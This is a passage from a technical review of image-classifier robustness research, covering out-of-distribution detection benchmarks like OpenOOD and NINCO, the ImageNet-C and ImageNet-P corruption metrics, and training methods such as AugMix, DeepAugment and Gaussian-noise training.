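Researchers who proposed new detectors usually reported that their methods beat the MSP, but they chose the unfamiliar data for the tests themselves. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Some evaluation choices favored the new methods. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were tuned on the test data in their original papers, and two image sets from the ODIN paper had visible artifacts that made detection trivial.

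OpenOOD is a shared benchmark that runs many detectors on the same classifiers and datasets. Its first version, from 2022, mostly used small images and a single training run per method. Some of the classes it supplied as training outliers also appeared in the test, so methods like Outlier Exposure could learn to recognize classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar. Version 1.5 keeps the training outliers separate from the test classes, adds a 200-class version of ImageNet and covers about 40 methods.

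It also divides the unfamiliar images into near and far groups. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near images show other everyday objects and the far ones show digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet has too many classes to divide the images this cleanly, so Zhang and colleagues counted a dataset as near if detectors did worse on it. These are the AUROCs for a selection of methods. Two of them, ReAct and ASH, alter the network's activations before computing the logits. ReAct caps large values, while ASH discards most values and adjusts the rest.

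| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbor | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
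| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is "no single winner". ASH has the best ImageNet scores in the table and the worst CIFAR-10 scores. The maximum logit beats the MSP by 4 points on far ImageNet images but by less than half a point on near ones. No method in their main comparison beat the MSP by more than 2.2 points on near ImageNet images, which are the harder and arguably more useful test.

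Outlier Exposure did best on CIFAR-10, but it had the advantage of training on extra data. It has no ImageNet-1K result because it is hard to find outlier images that don't overlap with the test images. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, it was 1.5 points better than the MSP on near images and 1.1 points worse on far ones. Zhang and colleagues found that outliers help mainly when they resemble the unfamiliar images in the test.

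A second set of tests added images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and a newly collected ImageNet test set to the familiar images. A good detector should treat a foggy photo of a goldfish as familiar, since "goldfish" is one of the classes. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near images, and the MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%. But the classifier labeled only 54% of the expanded set of familiar images correctly, so many of the false alarms must have been warnings about images it got wrong, which a developer might find useful.

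Labeling mistakes in the test sets cause the opposite problem. If a photograph in the "unfamiliar" set contains one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a detector loses points for correctly treating it as familiar. If 10% of the "unfamiliar" images are really familiar, even a perfect detector can only guess on those, so its AUROC is about 95% instead of 100%. To avoid this, Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues selected 5,879 images by hand for their NINCO dataset. They report in *In or Out?* (2023) that many detectors work better than earlier tests had suggested, but that many combinations of detector and classifier fail deliberately simple tests. A good average score therefore doesn't show that a detector will work with a different network.

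### Better classifiers and the detection of errors

The classifier may matter more than the choice of score. Vaze and colleagues studied open-set recognition, which combines ordinary classification with the detection of new classes. They found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting new ones across a set of small benchmarks. The correlation was weaker for a mixture of network types on ImageNet, at 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

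Vaze and colleagues then trained a better classifier for the MSP, with more training time, more data augmentation and softer training labels. On TinyImageNet, where the classifier learns 20 classes and has to detect 180 others, the MSP's AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. The leading specialized method had a reported AUROC of 78.2%, which rose to 82.5% when Vaze and colleagues improved its training too.

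The published MSP baseline averaged 79.0% over six benchmarks. Better training raised that to 92.8%, and then switching to the maximum logit raised it to 94.6%, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from training. Much of the apparent progress over the baseline had come from comparing new methods with a poorly trained classifier.

Higher accuracy doesn't always bring better detection, however. Zhang and colleagues tested two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on ImageNet. The transformers were about 5 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 but no better at detecting unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the detectors are better suited to networks like ResNet-50, and ASH and ReAct did much worse on the transformers.

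A detector that is good at finding new classes may be bad at finding errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers often claim to detect a classifier's failures but test only whether their method can tell that an image comes from another dataset. They compared methods on a wider range of failures, including errors on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes.

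The area under the risk–coverage curve is calculated by letting a system answer only when its confidence score is above a threshold, then averaging the error rate among those answers over all thresholds. Lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it also improves when the classifier makes fewer errors. This matters because a method that changes the classifier also changes the errors there are to detect. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-100 than a softmax baseline. That baseline averages the softmax over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off, which also makes the classifier more accurate. Its area under the risk–coverage curve was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

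No method in their comparison beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. With a vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the averaged error rate was 6.9% for the MSP, 7.9% for the maximum logit and 8.3% for the Mahalanobis detector. The newer detectors did better on some new classes. When the same classifier also received TinyImageNet images, the averaged error rate was 22.2% for the Mahalanobis detector and 25.5% for the MSP. A developer therefore has little reason to replace the MSP if they mainly expect blurred or noisy photographs, but may have good reason to if they expect new kinds of objects.

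Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding error puts the MSP at a disadvantage. Whether a top logit leads its only rival by 20 or by 30, a computer using standard 32-bit numbers stores the probability as exactly 1, so the MSP can't rank the two predictions. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit numbers raised the MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 86% to 95%. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax also helps. This rounding may partly explain some published results in which the maximum logit beat the MSP on transformers, since the maximum logit never goes through the softmax.

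### Whether the detectors answer the right question

In *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), Faruk Ahmed and Aaron Courville objected to using unrelated datasets as anomalies. Photographs of objects differ from pictures of house numbers in color, sharpness and layout as well as in subject, so a detector can score well without being useful for detecting new kinds of objects. A harder test is to hold out one class from a group of similar ones, such as the minivan from a set of cars. ODIN scored higher than the MSP for seven of ten cars held out this way, but its average was only 21.4, against 19.9 for the MSP.

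OpenOOD's near tests partly meet this objection. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of photographs, so they differ mainly in their classes. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better test data can't fix the basic problem. The MSP measures how uncertain the classifier is about which of its labels to choose, and feature distances measure how unusual an input's activations are, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

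Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, and they then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, so it gave the two almost the same features. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for dogs was 54%, close to guessing. The MSP can also fail on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several known classes, which makes the classifier unsure of the label. When they compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the MSP's AUROC was about 60%.

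They also reject the most obvious remedies:

- Adding a class for "anything else" works only if the training examples resemble what the classifier will meet later. With keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", a network could flag bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of their tests. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed, perhaps because the training had taught the network to be unsure about too many things.
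- Modeling the probability of the input, $p(x)$, measures how rare an input is, which is again a different question. Suppose familiar values center on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar data considers −2 and 2 equally improbable, although only 2 suggests the unfamiliar source.

These examples show that no detector built this way can be reliable for every kind of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues go further and call the approach "fundamentally flawed", which is harder to establish. Part of their evidence is a linear classifier that still made mistakes after they trained it on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They treat its error as a minimum for every feature-based detector, but it is a minimum only for detectors that draw a straight boundary, which a nearest-neighbor detector, for example, doesn't have to do.

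Another solution, from Jaeger and colleagues, is to ask whether the classifier's answer is wrong. This makes uncertainty about the label relevant. A photograph with two objects deserves a warning if the classifier is likely to choose the wrong one, even if both objects belong to known classes. The MSP still fails when a network confidently calls a dog a cat, but a sensible warning no longer counts as a mistake.

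Larger and more varied training data may also reduce the problem, because a network that has learned many kinds of differences is more likely to represent the one that matters. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, which Meta trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, detected unfamiliar images better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier in every test. Li and colleagues agree that such training generally helps, but report that even the largest DINOv2 model had more than 5% error in their linear test on difficult images.

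### The baseline in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues still describe the MSP as highly competitive, which is partly why they chose it for their critique. Researchers continue to report improvements with new methods. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, combine the maximum logit with several of the next largest ones. On ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, they report a 6.73% reduction in the unfamiliar inputs accepted, compared with using the maximum logit alone. *VOLTA* describes a score based on entropy, which uses all the softmax probabilities and reportedly beat the best detectors that work on existing classifiers. If so, the softmax probabilities contain useful information that the MSP doesn't use.

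*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that most detectors get worse when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as medical scans or factory inspection. ImageNet and CIFAR are too varied to reveal this. Outside vision, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses the MSP as one of its baselines for deciding whether a batch of data is unfamiliar to a model that makes predictions from tables.

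The MSP can also be used with vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. MCM, a detector designed for CLIP, treats the similarities as logits, applies a softmax and takes the largest value, so Zhang and colleagues consider it equivalent to the MSP. With such simple scores, CLIP was much better than an ImageNet classifier at detecting far images, but results on near images were mixed.

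*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes replacing MCM with LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and the others. It proves that LogitGap does better than MCM if the softmax temperature is above $2(K-1)$, or 1,998 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The proof doesn't cover an ordinary softmax, which has a temperature of 1.

Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model from 2019, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar pairs of sentences. They set a threshold that let 95% of those pairs through. More than 95% of the pairs from another dataset, SNLI, also passed, whichever uncertainty score they used, which is no better than guessing. However, SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may have judged many of those pairs correctly, and a detector meant to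 catch errors should let correct answers pass.

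## ImageNet-C: measuring error on corrupted images

ImageNet-C tests whether a classifier can still recognize a goldfish in a foggy photograph, whereas a detector can just flag the photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 types of artificial corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. This gives 75 corrupted copies of every image, or 3.75 million in all, and each copy keeps the original's label.

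Other researchers had shown that convolutional networks perform poorly on corrupted images. One group made Google's image-recognition service mislabel images by adding random specks of noise. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich say they wanted a standard dataset to stop researchers from changing the criteria for success or reporting only favorable results.

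### Average accuracy instead of the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of common corruptions, which can change an image much more than adversarial tests allow. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of images right under 14 types of corruption and none under the fifteenth. Its average accuracy is 84%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. An attacker who could choose the corruption would use the fifteenth every time. Ordinary weather and camera faults aren't chosen to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, so the average is a better guide to its accuracy under those conditions.

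The definition weights corruptions by their approximate frequency in the real world, while ImageNet-C counts all 15 types equally. In a place where one day in twenty is foggy, a classifier with 50% accuracy in fog and 90% in clear weather would be right 88% of the time, but equal weights would give 70%. An ImageNet-C score is useful for comparing classifiers on a fixed list of problems, but it does not predict how often a classifier will fail in use.

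### The corruptions and the rule about training

| Group | Test corruptions | Held out for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

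Most of these corruptions imitate a familiar fault. Gaussian noise can appear in photographs taken in poor light, and shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete particles. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, scatters wrongly colored pixels over the picture. Zoom blur happens when a camera moves quickly toward an object. The elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the image, is harder to connect with an everyday cause.

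Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the damage within each corruption type where they could. For example, each foggy image has its own fog cloud. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. The code page for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* strongly recommends using these files rather than generating the corruptions again, so that everyone tests on identical images.

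*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C's selection of corruptions, which includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotation, translation or occlusion (covering part of the object). This imbalance affects scores, because a method that only helps with noise improves three of the 15 results in the average.

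In the first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) wrote that a network should not train on any of the 75 corruptions. They relaxed this rule in the 2019 version, where they discourage such training and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Researchers may use any other training images, the usual crops and mirror images, and other distortions such as uniform noise. They can use the four held-out corruptions to tune a method before the final test.

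The rule is meant to test how a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen before. People can recognize objects through a new Instagram filter without practice. Networks did much worse in earlier studies, where training on one type of blur did not make them robust to other blurs. A network trained on the test corruptions could therefore score very well and still fail on new ones.

Allowing uniform noise is a weak point because it looks so much like the noise in the test. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how well people recognize objects under 14 corruptions and found no significant difference between people's results for uniform, Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Networks did respond differently to heavy uniform noise than to heavy Gaussian noise. In 2019 the exception may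 have looked harmless, since Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that a method that trains on uniform noise didn't help even with the noise corruptions.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the errors at the five severities and divides the total by AlexNet's:

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

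Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. AlexNet's average error was 82% on images with fog but only 57% on images with altered brightness, so without the division the harder corruptions would tend to dominate the result. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition.

Relative corruption error makes the same comparison after subtracting each network's error on clean images:

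$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

The original paper prints this without the inner brackets, which leaves it unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or five times. *DFM-X* (2023) includes the brackets, and its version matches the scores Hendrycks and Dietterich published.

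Here is an illustrative example for a single corruption. The clean errors are those of AlexNet and ResNet-50, but the corrupted errors are invented.

| Network | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Corrupted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 79.0% |
| Newer model | 23.9% | 40% | 52% | 66% | 80% | 88% | 65.2% |

The newer model's errors add up to 326 and AlexNet's to 395, so its corruption error is 326/395, or 82.5%. The relative version subtracts five times each model's clean error from its total, which leaves 206.5 for the newer model and 177.5 for AlexNet, a ratio of 116%. The newer model makes fewer mistakes at every severity, but corruption raises its error by 41.3 points on average, compared with 35.5 for AlexNet.

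Published mCE values are not always comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline could replace AlexNet, including one that is always wrong. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses the always-wrong baseline, so its "mCE" is a plain average error, and it includes the four held-out corruptions in that average. On the 15 test corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% with the AlexNet baseline and a plain average error of about 61%.

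*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the mCE, and notes that researchers have used slightly different test procedures. According to the ImageNet-C code page, another group's ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6%, almost 4 points worse than the original figure. Some improvements in the 2019 paper are smaller than that difference, so it is safer to compare a method with a baseline from the same group.

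### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet images:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6% | 111.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
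| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter, while relative mCE rose sharply and then returned to about its starting value. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" and that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images.

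That conclusion depends heavily on measuring robustness as a rise in error, in percentage points. The published corruption errors, multiplied by AlexNet's error on each corruption, give an average error on corrupted images of 78.9% for AlexNet and 61.0% for ResNet-50. The same figures support three different verdicts:

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in error from clean to corrupted images | 35 points | 37 points |
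| Share of clean accuracy kept | 37% | 51% |
| Corrupted error divided by clean error | 1.8 | 2.6 |

ResNet-50 is about as robust as AlexNet by the first measure, clearly more robust by the second and less robust by the third.

The main problem with the first measure is that a bad classifier has less accuracy to lose. AlexNet was right on only 56.5% of clean images, so its error could rise by at most 56.5 points, whereas ResNet-50's could rise by 76. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so it gets a perfect relative mCE of zero.

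The rise in error is still useful to a developer who has tested a model only on clean images. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76% on clean images to 39% on corrupted ones, and AlexNet's falls by about as much. But mCE is the better measure for choosing between the two for use on corrupted images, and ResNet-50 has lower error on all 15 corruptions.

The average barely changed because gains on some corruptions offset losses on others. ResNet-50's relative corruption error was 62% for brightness and 79% for fog, but 126% for frosted glass blur, 132% for JPEG compression and 146% for elastic transformations. By this measure, it handled changes in light and haze better than AlexNet did, but handled several kinds of damage to fine detail worse.

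The conclusion also doesn't apply to every network in the paper. DenseNets, which pass each layer's output to many later layers, and ResNeXts, which split layers into parallel branches, all had relative mCEs below 100%. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a lower mCE, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich took these results as a sign that corruption robustness might be a better measure of future progress than error on clean images.

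### The comparison with people

Directly after this analysis, Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "superhuman" classifiers were really subhuman, but they had not tested any people on ImageNet-C. In the 2018 version, they argue that relative robustness was still close to AlexNet's and must therefore be below the human level. They could also cite an earlier study in which people did better than networks on noisy and blurred images, even after the networks had trained on such images.

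Shen and colleagues later made the comparison with 7,718 participants recruited online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then chose one of 16 broad categories. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000 classes into the same 16.

A network scores 100% on the study's scale if it is at least as accurate as people at every level of corruption. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 57% for frosted glass blur and 52% for frost, which supports the "subhuman" verdict for networks of that period. None of the 21 networks in the study matched human accuracy across the whole range, although the best ones were more accurate than people when Gaussian noise had destroyed most of the picture.

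Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C's five fixed severities leave large gaps. They used an image-quality measure to estimate how much visual information each corrupted image had lost, from none to all of it. ImageNet-C covered 59% of this range for brightness but only 33% for motion blur and frosted glass blur. For Gaussian noise, nearly all images had lost at least half of their information. These gaps can change how models rank. Two versions of a network trained on artistically restyled images swapped places when the researchers tested Gaussian noise over the full range.

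The strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C may be too strong. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses ImageNet-C images but leaves out severity 5, because the damage often hides the object. If a person can't see the object, a classifier's error on that image is weak evidence about the classifier.

People can no longer be assumed to recognize distorted images better than models do. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested people and newer networks on six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data, and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

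### ImageNet-P and the stability of predictions

ImageNet-C measures whether an answer is right. Its companion, ImageNet-P, measures whether the answer stays the same when the image changes very slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames that starts with a clean ImageNet image. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. There are ten kinds of change:

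- Gaussian and shot noise
- motion and zoom blur
- snow and brightness
- translation, rotation, tilt and scaling

The flip probability is the chance that the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, it is

$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big\}$$

where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$. In a noise sequence the frames do not follow on from one another, so the formula compares each of them with the clean image instead.

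ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on scaling sequences, in which the object gradually changes size. That is nearly five changes of answer over 30 steps. AlexNet's flip probability was 23.5%. Dividing ResNet-18's flip probability by AlexNet's gives a flip rate of 66%. The mean flip rate, the counterpart of mCE, is the average of this rate over the ten kinds of change.

ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0%, so stability had improved a good deal while relative mCE had hardly changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not adjust this score for accuracy because they found no natural way to do it. The score does not use the correct labels. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a flip rate of zero, so the flip rate means little without the accuracy.

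Models with lower corruption error did not always give more stable predictions. VGG-19 had a higher mCE than ResNet-18 but a lower mean flip rate, 66.9% compared with 72.8%. A second score, the top-5 distance, measures how much the five most likely classes change places or drop off the list. Batch normalization, which standardizes the activations inside a network, slightly reduced VGG-19's flip rate but slightly worsened its top-5 distance. Hendrycks and Dietterich's statement that batch normalization made VGG-19 less robust to small changes is therefore true only of the top-5 distance.

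### Icons-50, the dataset that ImageNet-P replaced

In the 2018 version of the paper, the companion to ImageNet-C was Icons-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes, such as drinks and birds, from companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft. To test robustness to style, Hendrycks and Dietterich trained networks on the other companies' icons and tested them on Microsoft's. Accuracy was between 48.5% and 58.3%. Accuracy was at least 97% when they instead held out alternative versions of icons in styles the networks had seen in training, so a shortage of training data could not explain the low accuracy on Microsoft's icons.

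They also held out subtypes, such as ducks from the bird class, and the networks put the missing subtypes in the right class only 57.5% to 60.0% of the time. The 2019 version drops Icons-50, which the code page now lists as "From an Older Draft". The appendix still includes a subtype experiment using photographs from the full ImageNet collection. The paper no longer includes the style test, but Hendrycks returned to the question with ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, toys, embroidery and so on.

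### The fixes tried in the paper

Hendrycks and Dietterich first looked for ways to improve robustness without changing the classifier's design. One was histogram equalization, which speech researchers had used to standardize recordings. The version for images spreads out the brightness values within small regions, so washed-out areas regain contrast, and limits the effect to avoid exaggerating noise. They trained a ResNet-50 for five more passes through images processed this way. Its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%, and its error dropped slightly on nearly all corruptions and on clean images.

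Removing noise from images before classifying them raised mCE to 82.1%. The denoising program was supposed to leave clean images almost untouched, but Hendrycks and Dietterich think it blurred fine detail in images that had no noise, which increased error on the other corruptions more than it reduced error on the noisy ones. A test set of only noisy images could have made denoising look successful, which is a good argument for testing on many types of corruption.

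Averaging predictions over ten crops of an image improved accuracy but did not noticeably improve robustness beyond that gain. Smaller networks were slightly less robust than larger ones of similar accuracy, though one might expect their simplicity to help them generalize.

Multiscale networks process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side, while an ordinary convolutional network builds up a view of the whole image gradually. The two designs in the paper, Multigrid and MSDNet, had mCEs of 73.3% and 73.6%, even though both made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images. Multigrid was especially robust to noise, perhaps because the coarse view makes the network less sensitive to stray pixels. Neither design noticeably improved stability on ImageNet-P.

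Larger networks brought the biggest gains. Going from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 lowered mCE by 6 points, while clean error fell by only 1.9 points. The larger model also had a lower mean flip rate, 43.2% compared with 52.4%.

Adversarial logit pairing produced the most surprising result. This defense trains a network to give similar logits to an image and an adversarially altered copy of it, and other researchers had already found ways around it. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it reduced a network's flips by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The improvement covered noise, blur, weather and digital changes, none of which the defense was designed for.

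So a method can fail against attackers and still help with ordinary disturbances, which is a reason to measure the two kinds of robustness separately. It is less certain that the gain would be as large on full-sized images, because the 2018 version reports that corruption tests on even smaller images, 32 by 32 pixels, did not predict robustness on larger ones.

Adding artistically restyled copies of the ImageNet photographs to the training set gave an mCE of 69.3%, the lowest in the paper among methods that kept the ordinary ResNet-50 design. This is a form of data augmentation, which Hendrycks and his co-authors pursued next with AugMix and DeepAugment.

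## Methods that lowered corruption error, and what they had learned

AugMix produces training images that vary widely but are still recognizable. Earlier methods often applied several operations to an image in a row, such as rotating it, shifting it and inverting its bright areas, and after a few steps the result could look nothing like a photograph. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) keeps each chain of operations short and blends the results with the original image.

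### How AugMix works

For each training image, AugMix follows these steps:

1. Make three copies and apply a chain of one to three random operations to each copy. The operations include rotation, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of color levels), each at a random strength.
2. Blend the three copies using random weights that sum to one.
3. Blend the result with the original image, using another random weight.
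4. Repeat the process to get a second altered version.

If the three altered copies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original image has a weight of 0.4, the final image is 40% original and 30%, 18% and 12% of the three copies.

The classifier makes a prediction for the original and for both altered versions, which gives three sets of probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The training loss is

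$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}\big[p_i \,\|\, M\big], \qquad M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for the original image and its label $y$. The second term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average $M$. It is zero when the predictions agree, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalize disagreement.

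Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributes on CIFAR-10-C, a version of ImageNet-C made from the small CIFAR-10 photographs. A network with ordinary training had a 26.9% error. Applying one random chain to each image cut this to 17.0%, and adding the disagreement penalty cut it to 14.7%. Blending without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Random variety alone therefore accounted for almost two-thirds of the full method's improvement.

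AugMix also brought the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy, a concern of Hendrycks's since the softmax baseline. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over four network designs, fell from 23.0% to 8.5%. On ImageNet-P, the mean flip rate of a ResNet-50 fell from 57.2% to 37.4%.

### DeepAugment and the ResNet-50 results

DeepAugment, described in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), uses a second neural network to produce varied images. The method takes an image-to-image network, alters its weights or the signals passing between its layers, and saves the distorted images it outputs. Changes to the weights can include setting some to zero or reversing their signs. The output usually still shows the same object, but with strange colors, textures or outlines.

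"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced DeepAugment, which used two existing networks to make distorted copies of the ImageNet training set. One network, EDSR, enlarges low-resolution images, and the other, CAE, compresses images. The classifier trained on the originals and both distorted copies. EDSR alone lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 64.0%, CAE alone lowered it to 67.0%, and the two together lowered it to 60.4%. The choice of networks was arbitrary, and a variant that used untrained networks with random weights also worked on ImageNet-R.

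| Training method for ResNet-50 | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 76.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 94.0% |
| Stylized images | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6% |

The original AugMix paper reports an mCE of 68.4% for AugMix and 80.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Both figures are higher than in the other paper, but the improvement is about the same, 12 points in the original and 11 in the other.

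Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, which both distort ImageNet's training images, lowered mCE by 23 points with almost no change in clean error. In 2020, the combination reached an mCE of 44.5% on a larger network, ResNeXt-101. Pretraining the same network on about a billion labeled Instagram photographs, roughly a thousand times as much data as ImageNet, gave a worse score of 51.7%.

Adversarial training made corruption error much worse, partly because it nearly doubled the error on clean images. The effect varied by corruption. The adversarially trained network's corruption error was 118% for fog and 111% for contrast, both worse than AlexNet's, but its error for pixelation was slightly lower than with ordinary training. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the same pattern in a ResNet-152, whose accuracy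 in fog was 49.1% with ordinary training and 4.6% with adversarial training. They note that this disagrees with the original ImageNet-C paper's encouraging result for adversarial logit pairing on small images. The two experiments used different defenses and image sizes, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

### Training on noise

Rusak and colleagues also showed that training with plain Gaussian noise worked much better than researchers had thought. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with noise added to half the images in each batch. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 worked best, on a scale where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38.

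Training with Gaussian noise lowered mCE to 64%, slightly better than AugMix. But Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so this breaks the rule discouraging training on them. Rusak and colleagues put such scores in brackets and also report accuracy without the three noise corruptions. On the other 12, noise training still raised accuracy from 42.3% to 47.1%, but AugMix reached 50.4%.

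Noise training did not help with every corruption. Citing earlier experiments, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports that training on Gaussian noise makes networks less robust to fog and low contrast. In Rusak and colleagues' results, accuracy on foggy images fell from 46% to 44%, and accuracy on low-contrast images did not change.

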